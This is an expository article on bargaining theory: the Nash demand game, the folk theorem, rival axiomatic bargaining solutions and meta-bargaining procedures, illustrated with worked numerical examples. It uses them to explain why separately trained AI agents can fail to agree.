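# Rival bargaining solutions and multiple equilibria: why reasonable AI agents can fail to agree

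## Why equilibrium does not settle who gets what: the Nash demand game and the folk theorem

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that deals with parties who can all gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over a price or a firm and a union negotiating wages. Before 1950, most economists thought that theory could only place the outcome somewhere between the worst terms each side could accept, and that bargaining skill would decide where. The mathematician John Nash broke with that view in papers published between 1950 and 1953, and later theorists proposed several precise rules for the division that rational or fair-minded parties should reach. Those rules often give different divisions. Since 2020, researchers have been studying what this implies for AI agents that different developers train separately and then deploy to deal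 with one another.

Suppose a machine is worth 200 euros to its owner and 300 to a buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, with a total gain of 100 euros to share. Game theorists measure such gains in *utility*, a number for how much a party values an outcome, including a gamble. Someone who values 40 euros for certain as much as a coin flip for 100 or nothing gives the 40 half the utility of the 100. For parties who care only about money and do not mind risk, utility and money coincide. The examples below assume such parties unless otherwise stated.

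A *bargaining problem* is the set of payoff pairs that two parties can reach by agreement, together with the *disagreement point*, the payoffs they get if they fail to agree. Without a sale, neither the owner nor the buyer gains anything, so their disagreement point is (0, 0). The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes at which neither party can gain unless the other loses. In this example, it contains every division of the full 100.

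A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Nash introduced it in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), and in his doctoral thesis he argued that rational players should end up in one. A theory of rational play ought to make a single prediction, which the players can work out and which gives none of them a reason to act differently once they know it. Only an equilibrium meets these conditions. The economist Eric van Damme pointed out that this argument depends on there being only one prediction, at a Nobel seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). In a game with many equilibria, a player can know all of them and still not know which one the other player has in mind. This problem, which game theorists call *equilibrium selection*, is common in bargaining.

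### Dividing a pie of 100

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, turned bargaining into a game with explicit moves. Two players simultaneously name the share each wants. If the two demands fit within what is available, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get the disagreement payoff. Nash assumed an umpire who holds the players to their demands, so neither can make a second offer if the demands are incompatible.

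Let the pie be 100 and the disagreement payoff zero, and suppose player 2 demands 40. Player 1 does best by demanding 60, since demanding 61 would yield nothing and demanding 59 would leave one unit unclaimed. If player 1 demands 60, player 2 does best by demanding 40 for the same reason, so (60, 40) is an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to (50, 50), (83, 17) and every other pair (x, 100 − x), so every point on the Pareto frontier is an equilibrium.

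It is also an equilibrium for both players to demand 100. Both get nothing, but neither can gain by changing only their own demand, because any positive demand still clashes with the other player's 100. In other equilibria the players randomise. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) mentions one in which both choose between 30 and 70. A demand of 30 always fits, so it earns 30 for certain. A demand of 70 also earns 30 on average if the other player demands 30 with probability 3/7. The players then clash about a third of the time, and together they collect 60 of the 100 on average.

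A player's best demand therefore depends entirely on what they expect the other to demand. A player who expects the other to demand 30, for example, should demand 70. If player 1 thinks they are in the equilibrium (60, 40) while player 2 thinks they are in (40, 60), both demand 60. These demands are incompatible, so both players get nothing, even though each made the best reply to what they expected.

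People would often split the pie in half, and Rasmusen notes that economists justify this assumption by treating 50–50 as a focal point, an outcome that stands out to both sides. It is also the only division on the frontier that treats the players alike. But the definition of equilibrium does not favor 50–50, since (83, 17) satisfies it too. The case for 50–50 also weakens once the parties differ in what they could gain or in how they value money, because "half" could then mean half of several different things.

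### Nash's way out

Nash called this problem a "troublesome non-uniqueness". To address it, he replaced the sharp limit of 100 with a gradual one, so that demands totaling slightly more than 100 still had some chance of being met, and that chance fell quickly as the total rose. He found the equilibria of this "smoothed" game, then reduced the smoothing toward zero to see which equilibria of the original game they approached.

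The blur matters because it makes the risk of disagreement rise gradually with each player's demand. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, explains the trade-off with players who are unsure of the exact size of the pie. A player who asks for slightly more gains a little if the demands fit, but makes it less likely that they fit, and loses their whole share if they don't. Suppose the two demands are 70 and 30, an agreement is nearly certain, and one more unit of demand lowers its chance by two percentage points. The player with 30 gains about 1 by asking for another unit and risks 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, so they ask for more. The player with 70 would risk 1.4 for the same gain, so they ask for less. The two demands move towards each other until both are 50, where the gain and the risk are both 1.

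In *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, Duman and Trockel (2020) set the chance that the two demands fit at 1 for totals up to 100 and at exp(−(s/100 − 1)²/ε) for any larger total s, where ε sets the amount of blur. This formula allows an exact calculation. With ε = 0.01, the game has a single equilibrium, in which both players demand about 50.5 and the demands fit with a probability of 99 per cent. With ε = 0.0001, both demand 50.005. When utility is not proportional to money, the equilibrium approaches the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains as ε approaches zero. Later authors call this division the Nash solution.

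How much this proves is disputed. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in an early textbook that Duman and Trockel quote, accepted the mathematics but wrote, "we fail to see why it is relevant". Part of the problem is that the players' beliefs must match. In Nash's smoothed game, they are uncertain which pairs of demands are feasible, but both must assign the same probability to any given pair being feasible, and each must know that the other does.

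Duman and Trockel let the two players differ. If player 1 raises the common chance of a fit to the power 1.25 and player 2 raises it to the power 0.83, player 1 in effect treats every overshoot as more likely than player 2 does. The equilibria then converge on 40 for player 1 and 60 for player 2. Other powers can produce any efficient split that gives both players something, and Duman and Trockel conclude that the symmetric point is no more stable than its neighbours. Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2018), in *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty in the Nash Demand Game*, reach a similar result with players who are unsure of each other's demands rather than of the pie. If both are equally unsure, the Nash solution emerges; otherwise the less unsure player gets the larger share.

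According to van Damme, the smoothed game has only one equilibrium provided that the chance of a fit varies "regularly". Uniqueness fails, for example, if the pie is equally likely to have any size between 100 and 110. Raising total demand from 100 to 101 then lowers the chance of a fit by ten percentage points, so a player who already has 10 or more does not gain by asking for the extra unit. Every division of 100 that gives each player at least 10 is therefore an equilibrium, and narrowing the range of sizes only adds more.

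John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later built a general theory of equilibrium selection that agrees with Nash's result in simple games. This agreement is weaker support for the result than it seems, because they wrote that they had wanted their central concept to reproduce it. Smoothing still gives a definite answer when two players have the same picture of the situation and know that they do. Nash had already assumed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that each party has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Smoothing also requires the players to share beliefs about risk.

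Another approach is to change the procedure. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the players take turns making offers and lose a little with every delay. As Serrano explains, this game still has many Nash equilibria, but only one in which the players would actually carry out every threat. If each round of delay costs 5 per cent of the pie, the player who goes first gets about 51 of the 100, and the other accepts at once. This result depends on both parties being bound to this procedure, and Serrano describes other procedures that lead to other divisions. Parties who are free to choose how they negotiate therefore have the same conflict over which procedure to use.

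### The folk theorem

The demand game is played once. A long relationship usually widens the range of possible outcomes. Game theorists knew this result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it, so it is called the folk theorem. It applies when two patient players repeat a game without a known end. They can then sustain as an equilibrium any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of joint play produces, as long as each player gets more than it could still get if the other did everything possible to keep its payoff low.

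The early version relied on threats of endless punishment that the punisher might not want to carry out. James Friedman avoided this problem for payoffs better than those of an equilibrium of the one-round game, since the players can punish by going back to that equilibrium. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, proved a general version with credible threats for players who do not discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended it to players who do. Their result holds for two players, and for larger groups under a further condition on the range of possible payoffs.

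The Prisoner's Dilemma, which the mathematician Albert Tucker devised in 1950 for a talk to psychologists, is small enough to work through by hand. Each player either cooperates or defects, and each cell gives player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 2. That is also the most either can guarantee alone. Now suppose the game repeats forever with a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that a payoff in the next round counts for 95 per cent of the same payoff today. Both players cooperate until someone defects, after which both defect forever. Cooperating is worth 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60. Defecting brings 5 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 38 = 43. Neither player therefore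 gains by defecting, and average payoffs of (3, 3) can be sustained in equilibrium. With these payoffs, the same strategy works for any discount factor of at least 2/3.

A lopsided plan also works. Player 1 always cooperates, while player 2 cooperates for three rounds and defects in every fourth. Any departure from this plan again leads to permanent defection. Over each cycle player 1 averages (3 + 3 + 3 + 0)/4 = 2.25 and player 2 averages (3 + 3 + 3 + 5)/4 = 3.5. (With discounting the averages are nearer 2.31 and 3.46, because the defection comes late in the cycle.) Player 1 has reason to resent the plan but still does better by following it. Player 1's temptation to defect is strongest in the third round, just before player 2 defects, when following the plan is worth 44.6 in total and defecting is worth 43. Player 2 gets far more than 43 by following the plan, and so has even less reason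 to leave. If the roles are reversed, the same reasoning supports average payoffs of (3.5, 2.25).

Efficient plans like these can give player 1 any average from just above 2 to just below 3.67, if the players are patient enough. Many more equilibria lie below the Pareto frontier, including permanent defection. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses a version of the game in which mutual defection gives each player 1, and concludes that saying two agents "reached an equilibrium" of it "conveys almost nothing". One has to ask which equilibrium they reached, and the reasons for preferring one to another have to come from something other than the equilibrium concept.

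The folk theorem can fail when both players know which round is the last. They will defect in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin found, however, that a long finite game again has many equilibria if there is a small chance that a player is irrational in some particular way. The result also depends on what players can observe. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) concerns strategies that remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. A folk theorem still holds for these when the players see each other's moves. When each player gets only private and independent signals of what the other did, the only such equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both to defect in every round, which removes the selection problem but also the gains from cooperation.

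### Strategies from different equilibria

Now suppose each player follows the plan that favours them. Player 1 uses the strategy from (3.5, 2.25), player 2 uses the one from (2.25, 3.5), and each plans to defect in the fourth round. They cooperate for three rounds, then both defect in the fourth. Each sees a defection that their own plan does not allow, so both defect in every later round. Each gets a discounted average of 2.14, less than the 2.31 either would have got by accepting the other's plan.

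A moderate demand from one player does not prevent this. If player 2 instead insists on equal cooperation, player 1's defection in the fourth round still triggers the punishment, and the two end with average payoffs of about 2.19 and 2.18. The essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* likewise describes how players who make incompatible demands and punish forever can end in permanent mutual defection.

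The mismatch does limited damage in this example because permanent defection still yields 2 a round, but it does more damage where conflict is more harmful. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) considers a repeated game of Chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both suffer if neither does. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy can do "arbitrarily badly" against someone whose strategy belongs to a different equilibrium. Examining one player's strategy alone will not reveal this danger, because the same strategy does well against a partner playing the same equilibrium.

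## Three rules for a fair division: Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian, 1950 to 1977

In his 1950 paper on the bargaining problem, three years before he published the demand game, Nash left out the players' moves and asked what properties a reasonable agreement should have. Economists call such properties *axioms*. A *bargaining solution*, or *rule*, is a function that picks one outcome for every bargaining problem. A few axioms can be enough to exclude every rule but one.

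Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that a rule can be read in two ways. It can be a prediction of what two rational bargainers would agree on, which is how Nash meant his, or advice to an arbitrator who wants to be fair. An axiom that suits one use may not suit the other.

For the owner and the buyer of the machine, all three rules below give a price of 250 euros. They give different answers when the parties value the goods differently. Suppose two agents divide a pie. Agent 1 values a share x at 2x, agent 2 values the rest at √(1 − x), and both get zero if they fail to agree. The square root makes agent 2 averse to risk. A quarter of the pie for certain is worth √0.25 = 0.5 to agent 2, as much as a coin flip for the whole pie or nothing. Agent 1 would want half the pie for certain in exchange for the same coin flip.

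### The product of gains

The *Nash solution*, the limit of the equilibria of the smoothed demand game, picks the agreement that maximizes (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs. It excludes any agreement that gives a party less than its disagreement payoff. For the pie, the solution maximizes 2x√(1 − x), so x = 2/3 and agent 1 gets 66.7 per cent of the pie. At that point, giving agent 1 a little more pie would raise its utility by the same percentage as it would lower agent 2's.

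Multiplying utilities looks like an odd way to be fair. Nash's argument for it was that no other rule satisfies these four axioms:

- Efficiency: the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same payoff.
- Independence of utility scale: measuring a party's utility in other units, or from another zero, does not change the agreement.
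- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes drop out but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

The scale axiom follows from how game theorists measure utility. The numbers x and 2x describe the same preferences for agent 1, including preferences over gambles, so replacing one with the other should not change the agreement. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small goods, and under Nash's rule Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but this does not mean Bill got the better deal, because their units cannot be compared.

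The proof that the axioms select the outcome with the largest product of gains is short. In any bargaining problem, the scale axiom lets us choose units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). No available outcome can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If (1.8, 0.4) were available, for example, the parties could agree on a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of (1, 1) and a 10 per cent chance of (1.8, 0.4), which would be worth (1.08, 0.94) to them. The product of those two numbers is about 1.015, so (1, 1) would not have the largest product. The same reasoning excludes every other outcome with a total above 2, if the lottery gives it a small enough chance.

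All the available outcomes therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set with the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 as its edge. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). Removing the extra outcomes leaves (1, 1) available, so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to keep choosing it. Changing the units back turns (1, 1) into the outcome with the largest product in the original problem.

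Without the symmetry axiom, the other three allow a family of rules that maximize the product of one person's gain raised to a power p and the other's raised to 1 − p. The axioms do not determine p, which Kıbrıs describes as bargaining power. With p = 0.4, two people who care only about money split 100 euros 40–60, the same division that Duman and Trockel obtained from players with unequal beliefs about risk.

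### Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection

Most of the criticism fell on the fourth axiom. Nash defended it by imagining two people who agree on a fair bargain when many are open to them. They should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the others, and with fewer bargains to choose from, they should still settle on the same one. Thomson (2022) notes in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that Nash had some misgivings about the axiom by 1953. Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that removing outcomes can weaken one party's position more than the other's.

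Two people who care only about money would split the 100 euros equally. If a law then limits player 2 to at most 50, the Nash solution is still 50–50, because the law removed only divisions that the players would not have chosen. But player 2 now gets the most the law allows, while player 1 gets half of the most player 1 could get. Whether the removed divisions were irrelevant depends on whether the most a party could get should affect the share it is due.

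In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), the game theorists Kalai and Smorodinsky thought that it should. Their case against Nash rests on two bargaining problems, both with disagreement at (0, 0). In the first, the frontier runs in straight lines through (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75), where the product of the payoffs is 0.5625. In the second, the frontier runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) and then drops vertically to (1, 0). For any positive payoff to player 1, player 2 can now get more than before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), where the product is 0.7, and player 2's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.70. According to the notes in *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015), player 2 has "good reasons" to demand more in the second problem than in the first.

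Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the disputed axiom with *individual monotonicity*. If new outcomes become available and the other party's best possible payoff stays the same, a party should not end up with less. Together with efficiency, symmetry and the scale axiom, this again leaves one rule. Howard Raiffa had proposed it in 1953 without these axioms. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for:

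(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the highest payoffs each player could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. The rule picks the point on the frontier where the two fractions are equal. On the original frontier it gives (0.75, 0.75), as Nash's rule does. On the expanded frontier it gives each player 1/1.3, or about 0.77, so both gain a little.

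In the pie example, agent 1 can get a payoff of at most 2 and agent 2 at most 1. Their payoffs are equal fractions of these maximums when x = √(1 − x), so agent 1 gets 61.8 per cent of the pie and each agent gets 61.8 per cent of its maximum payoff.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's proof starts from a symmetric set smaller than the full problem and enlarges it, whereas Nash's starts from a larger one and shrinks it. They choose units so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and each party's best payoff is 1. Their solution is then a point with equal payoffs, (k, k). They first consider only the outcomes in the four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1). That figure is symmetric, so any rule that satisfies the axioms must choose (k, k). They then add the remaining outcomes. Both best payoffs are still 1, so the axioms don't allow either party to lose. Since (k, k) is on the frontier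 of the full problem, neither can gain unless the other loses, so the rule must still choose (k, k).

Individual monotonicity does not protect a player from losing when new options raise the other player's best payoff. While the law about the 100 euros holds, the best payoffs are 100 for player 1 and 50 for player 2, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 66.7 and 33.3. Repealing the law removes no options, but it raises player 2's best payoff to 100. The division returns to 50–50, and player 1 loses almost 17 euros.

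### Equal gains and comparable utilities

Kalai proposed a rule without this defect in 1977, in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. The *egalitarian solution* gives both parties the same gain, measured in utility, and makes that gain as large as possible:

u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂

The egalitarian rule can also be stated as maximizing the smaller of the two gains. Saglam connects it with the philosopher John Rawls, whose 1971 theory of justice gave priority to the worst-off. For the pie, the gains are equal when 2x = √(1 − x). Agent 1 then gets 39.0 per cent of the pie, and both agents have a utility of 0.78.

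The main argument for the rule is *strong monotonicity*: adding outcomes never makes either party worse off, whatever happens to anyone's best payoff. Two parties who follow the egalitarian solution therefore have no reason to hide or block a new opportunity. Kalai also cited what he called "step-by-step negotiations". Suppose the players with the two frontiers first settle on (0.75, 0.75), then discover the expanded frontier and bargain again with their first deal as the disagreement point. Under the egalitarian solution they end at about (0.77, 0.77), the same result as in a single negotiation. Under the Nash solution they end at about (0.79, 0.76) in two stages but at (1, 0.7) in one. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution they also end at (0.79, 0.76) in two stages, but at (0.77, 0.77) in one. Because the result under these last two rules depends on the agenda, the parties could disagree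 about whether to bargain in stages before they had discussed any terms.

The egalitarian rule violates the scale axiom. Equal gains are meaningful only if the two agents' units of utility are comparable. Writing agent 1's utility as x instead of 2x leaves its preferences unchanged, but the condition for equal gains becomes x = √(1 − x), and agent 1's share rises from 39.0 to 61.8 per cent. Kalai's theorem in its general form covers *proportional* rules, which keep the gains in some fixed ratio. With the original utilities and a ratio of 2 to 1 in agent 1's favor, agent 1 also gets 61.8 per cent. Choosing the ratio is therefore equivalent to choosing the units, and the agents' preferences do not determine that choice.

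*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes this difference as a fundamental divide in bargaining theory. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, utilities are numbers with no meaning beyond one person's preferences, while under the egalitarian solution they stand for something concrete, such as willingness to pay. This can be an advantage when, for example, an arbitrator has to divide painkillers between someone with a broken leg and someone with a mild headache. The arbitrator will want to compare their pain, but a rule that satisfies the scale axiom cannot use that comparison.

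### Four divisions of one pie

Researchers who study bargaining between AI agents have also used the *utilitarian rule*, which maximizes the sum of utilities, u₁ + u₂. It too relies on comparable units. Agent 1's utility rises at a constant rate of 2 as its share of the pie grows, while agent 2 loses utility at an increasing rate as its own share shrinks. The sum is largest where the two rates are equal, which happens when agent 2 has 1/16 of the pie, so agent 1 gets 93.75 per cent.

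| Rule | Agent 1's share | Payoffs (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 1's share if its utility is x instead of 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7% | 1.33, 0.58 | 66.7% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8% | 1.24, 0.62 | 61.8% |
| Egalitarian | 39.0% | 0.78, 0.78 | 61.8% |
| Utilitarian | 93.75% | 1.88, 0.25 | 75% |

The utilitarian rule also ignores the disagreement point. If agent 2 could get 0.3 by walking away, the rule would still give it 0.25, and agent 2 would refuse. Kıbrıs notes that restricting the rule to agreements that both parties prefer to disagreement can fix this. When both parties value money at the same constant rate, the rule may not pick a single outcome. For the machine, every price between 200 and 300 euros gives the same total.

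None of the four rules gives each agent half the pie. They use only the payoffs, so they cannot take into account an arbitrator's view that the pie itself should be shared equally, or that the person who baked it deserves more. Kıbrıs reports that critics of the theory have made this objection, and it applies to all the rules he surveys.

Agent 2 gets less than half under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions because it is risk-averse. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that under both rules a party does better when its opponent is more risk-averse, so agent 2 has a reason to hide its risk aversion. If it could pass for an agent that values the pie at 1 − x, either rule would award an equal split. As the last column of the table suggests, agent 1 gains by understating how much it values pie under the egalitarian solution and by overstating it under the utilitarian rule. An agent's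 stated utilities are therefore weak evidence for any of these divisions unless the other side can check them.

### Why no further axiom has settled the choice

The next table shows which rules satisfy which axioms when two parties bargain.

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if ties are broken evenly |
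| Independence of utility scale | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | Yes | No |

"Weakly" means that the egalitarian solution never picks an outcome that could be improved for both agents, but it may pick one that could be improved for one agent without making the other worse off. Suppose agent 1 can get at most 1 and agent 2 at most 2, and neither limit depends on what the other gets. The egalitarian solution picks (1, 1), although (1, 2) is available and would give agent 2 more without giving agent 1 less. This cannot happen in problems like the pie, where giving one agent more always means giving the other less.

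No rule in the table satisfies every axiom, and the theorems show that none could. Nash and his critics of 1975, Kalai and Smorodinsky, all accept efficiency, symmetry and the scale axiom. Adding independence of irrelevant alternatives to these three leaves only the Nash solution, while adding individual monotonicity leaves only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Since these are different rules, no rule can satisfy all five axioms. A rule that satisfies both of the disputed axioms must violate at least one of the three shared ones, as the egalitarian solution violates the scale axiom. A new axiom can favor one rule over another, but it cannot remove this conflict, and people who prefer the other rule can reject the new axiom.

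Counting the theorems that favour each solution does not help much either. *Bargaining Solutions* (2011) quotes at length from Thomson's introduction to a collection of papers, where he writes that the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are the only ones that have consistently emerged from the literature, and that Nash's has come up somewhat more often. He warns against reading much into this lead, because theorists like axioms that simplify a problem by declaring some feature of it irrelevant, and the Nash solution satisfies many of those. The monotonicity axioms behind the other two solutions are, in his words, "readily understood and endorsed by the man on the street".

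Later work has tended to add more rules. Peitler requires that a rational party be neither better nor worse off for randomizing over its actions, and finds that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both fail this requirement. Only the *relative utilitarian* rule satisfies it together with more standard axioms. This rule rescales each party's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then maximizes the sum. For the pie, it gives agent 1 exactly 75 per cent, a fifth answer to the same problem. Arbitrators with no stake in the outcome could choose among the five by deciding which axioms matter most, but Nalebuff (2019) warns that bargainers will pick the axioms that favor their own position.

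## When each side brings its own rule: colliding demands and bargaining over the rule, 1986 to 2023

Suppose the two agents with the pie play Nash's demand game, and each asks for the share that its own favorite rule gives it. The Nash solution gives agent 1 66.7 per cent, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution 61.8 and the egalitarian solution 39.0, with the rest going to agent 2. The table shows how much of the pie the two ask for in total, in per cent:

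| | Agent 2 follows Nash | Agent 2 follows Kalai–Smorodinsky | Agent 2 follows egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 follows Nash | 100 | 104.9 | 127.6 |
| Agent 1 follows Kalai–Smorodinsky | 95.1 | 100 | 122.8 |
| Agent 1 follows egalitarian | 72.4 | 77.2 | 100 |

If agent 1 follows the Nash solution and agent 2 the egalitarian one, their demands total 127.6 per cent of the pie and both get nothing. If they swap rules, their demands total 72.4 per cent and 27.6 per cent goes unclaimed. For any two rules that divide the whole pie, the total is 100 per cent plus the share agent 1's rule gives agent 1, minus the share agent 2's rule would give agent 1. The demands are therefore incompatible whenever each agent follows the rule that gives it the larger share.

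The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are less than five percentage points apart, but two agents who disagree only about which of them to use still lose the entire pie, just as they would over a larger difference. If each agent picked one of the three rules at random, a third of the pairs would collide. If each picked the rule that favors it, as Nalebuff expects bargainers to do, every pair would collide.

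Now suppose the agents know the table and choose their rules strategically. If agent 2 follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, agent 1 gets nothing by following Nash, 39.0 per cent by following the egalitarian rule and 61.8 per cent by following Kalai–Smorodinsky, so it does best to match agent 2. The same holds if agent 2 follows either of the other rules, and agent 2 also does best to match agent 1. All three matching pairs are therefore Nash equilibria, but agent 1 prefers (Nash, Nash) and agent 2 prefers (egalitarian, egalitarian). Choosing a rule is thus a bargaining problem too, with three possible agreements instead of a continuous range.

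### Van Damme's procedure

Economists call bargaining over the rule *meta-bargaining*. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit Eric van Damme with the first model of it. In that model, from *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986), each player announces a rule instead of a demand. Each player's demand is then the payoff their own rule gives them. If both demands can be met, the players get them. Otherwise the procedure deletes every outcome that gives either player more than they demanded, applies both rules to what is left, and repeats. If the demands remain incompatible in every round but converge to a feasible outcome, the players get that outcome.

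Suppose agent 1 announces the Nash solution and agent 2 the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They ask for 66.7 and 38.2 per cent of the pie, which add up to more than the whole. The first deletion lowers agent 1's best possible payoff from 2 to 1.33, or by 33 per cent, and agent 2's from 1 to 0.62, or by 38 per cent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of their best payoffs, so agent 2's larger fall reduces its claim to about 35.6 per cent. Agent 1 still asks for 66.7 per cent. In the next two rounds agent 2's claim falls to 34.4 and then 33.9 per cent. The excess over the whole pie roughly halves each time, and the demands converge on the Nash division.

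Agent 1 never has to give way because the Nash solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. When the demands clash, the division that agent 1 proposes gives agent 1 exactly what it asked for and agent 2 less than it asked for. The deletion therefore leaves this division in place, and a rule that satisfies the axiom keeps choosing it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates the axiom, so deleting outcomes that neither agent proposed can change its choice.

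This makes it an equilibrium for both agents to announce the Nash solution. If one agent announces it, the other can get at most its own Nash payoff, which it can secure by announcing the Nash solution too. For the pie, it is not an equilibrium for both agents to announce the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because agent 1 could gain 4.9 percentage points by switching to the Nash solution.

Van Damme proved that if the players choose from a particular class of rules, the Nash solution is the only one that is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. The rules in this class are efficient, symmetric, independent of utility scale and *risk-sensitive*, meaning a party does better when its opponent is more risk-averse. For any one problem, the outcomes these rules select form an unbroken stretch of the frontier. Van Damme also showed that a much weaker axiom, recursivity, can replace the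 disputed independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The limit on the players' choices excludes the egalitarian solution, which depends on the scale of utility. If agent 2 could announce that rule against agent 1's Nash solution, neither would ever change its demand, because both rules satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives and both proposed divisions would survive every deletion. Their demands would still total 127.6 per cent after a thousand rounds. Van Damme's procedure settles the milder disagreements in the table, but it leaves out the rule that causes the worst ones. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, designed a different game that allows every rule and any number of players, and it still supports the Nash solution.

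The procedure can also waste part of the pie. If agent 1 announces the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and agent 2 the Nash solution, their demands are compatible immediately and 4.9 per cent of the pie goes unclaimed. Elisabeth Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, proposed a modified version that avoids inefficient outcomes and leads to the same conclusions about the Nash solution. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, raise the disagreement point in steps, instead of cutting off the best outcomes, until it approaches the frontier and nothing is left to dispute.

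### Does a procedure make agreement easier?

Other procedures lead to other rules. Youngsub Chun changed van Damme's mechanism so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution passes van Damme's test. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) describes this change and repairs some defects in Chun's version, including its inefficiency. Naeve-Steinweg (1997) changed Chun's mechanism in another way to obtain the egalitarian solution in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*. Agents who expect equilibrium play would therefore expect agent 1 to get 66.7 per cent of the pie under van Damme's procedure, 61.8 under Chun's and 39.0 under Naeve-Steinweg's. Agent 1 gets the most under van Damme's procedure, so it has the same reason to insist on that procedure as it had to insist on the Nash solution.

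In a bankruptcy, the amount each creditor receives can depend heavily on the rule for dividing what is left. A firm has 60 euros left and owes 60 to creditor A and 30 to creditor B. Equal awards would give each of them 30. Division in proportion to the debts would give A 40 and B 20, and equal losses would give A 45 and B 15. So A argues for equal losses and B for equal awards.

Chun's procedure reduces each creditor's claim to the most that either proposed rule would give that creditor. A's claim falls from 60 to 45, while B's stays at 30. Equal losses would now give A only 37.5, so A's claim falls again, and it keeps falling towards 30. Each creditor ends up with 30, as B wanted. Carmen Herrero's procedure instead starts by paying each creditor the least that either rule would give, which is 30 for A and 15 for B. The creditors then apply their rules to the remaining 15 euros and to what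 the firm still owes them. Equal losses would give A all 15, because the firm still owes A more, while B's rule would give A 7.5. A receives the smaller amount, then 3.75 in the next round and so on, up to a total of 45. A therefore gets the division it wanted, although both creditors proposed the same rules as before.

Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009) tested these procedures, and one that favors proportional division, in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*. They had 300 students play games based on the procedures, and under each one play quickly converged on the rule it favors. They concluded that choosing a procedure may amount to choosing a rule.

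In another game, players received the share their chosen rule gave them only if a majority chose the same rule. Agreement on any of the three rules was an equilibrium, and the students overwhelmingly settled on proportional division, especially when the instructions described a bankruptcy. So people can sometimes coordinate on a rule that theory does not single out. This result is less reassuring for two parties, who have no majority to defer to. Herrero and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gächter and Riedl in which people negotiated freely and reached agreements closer to equal awards, although proportional division did best in a questionnaire about fairness.

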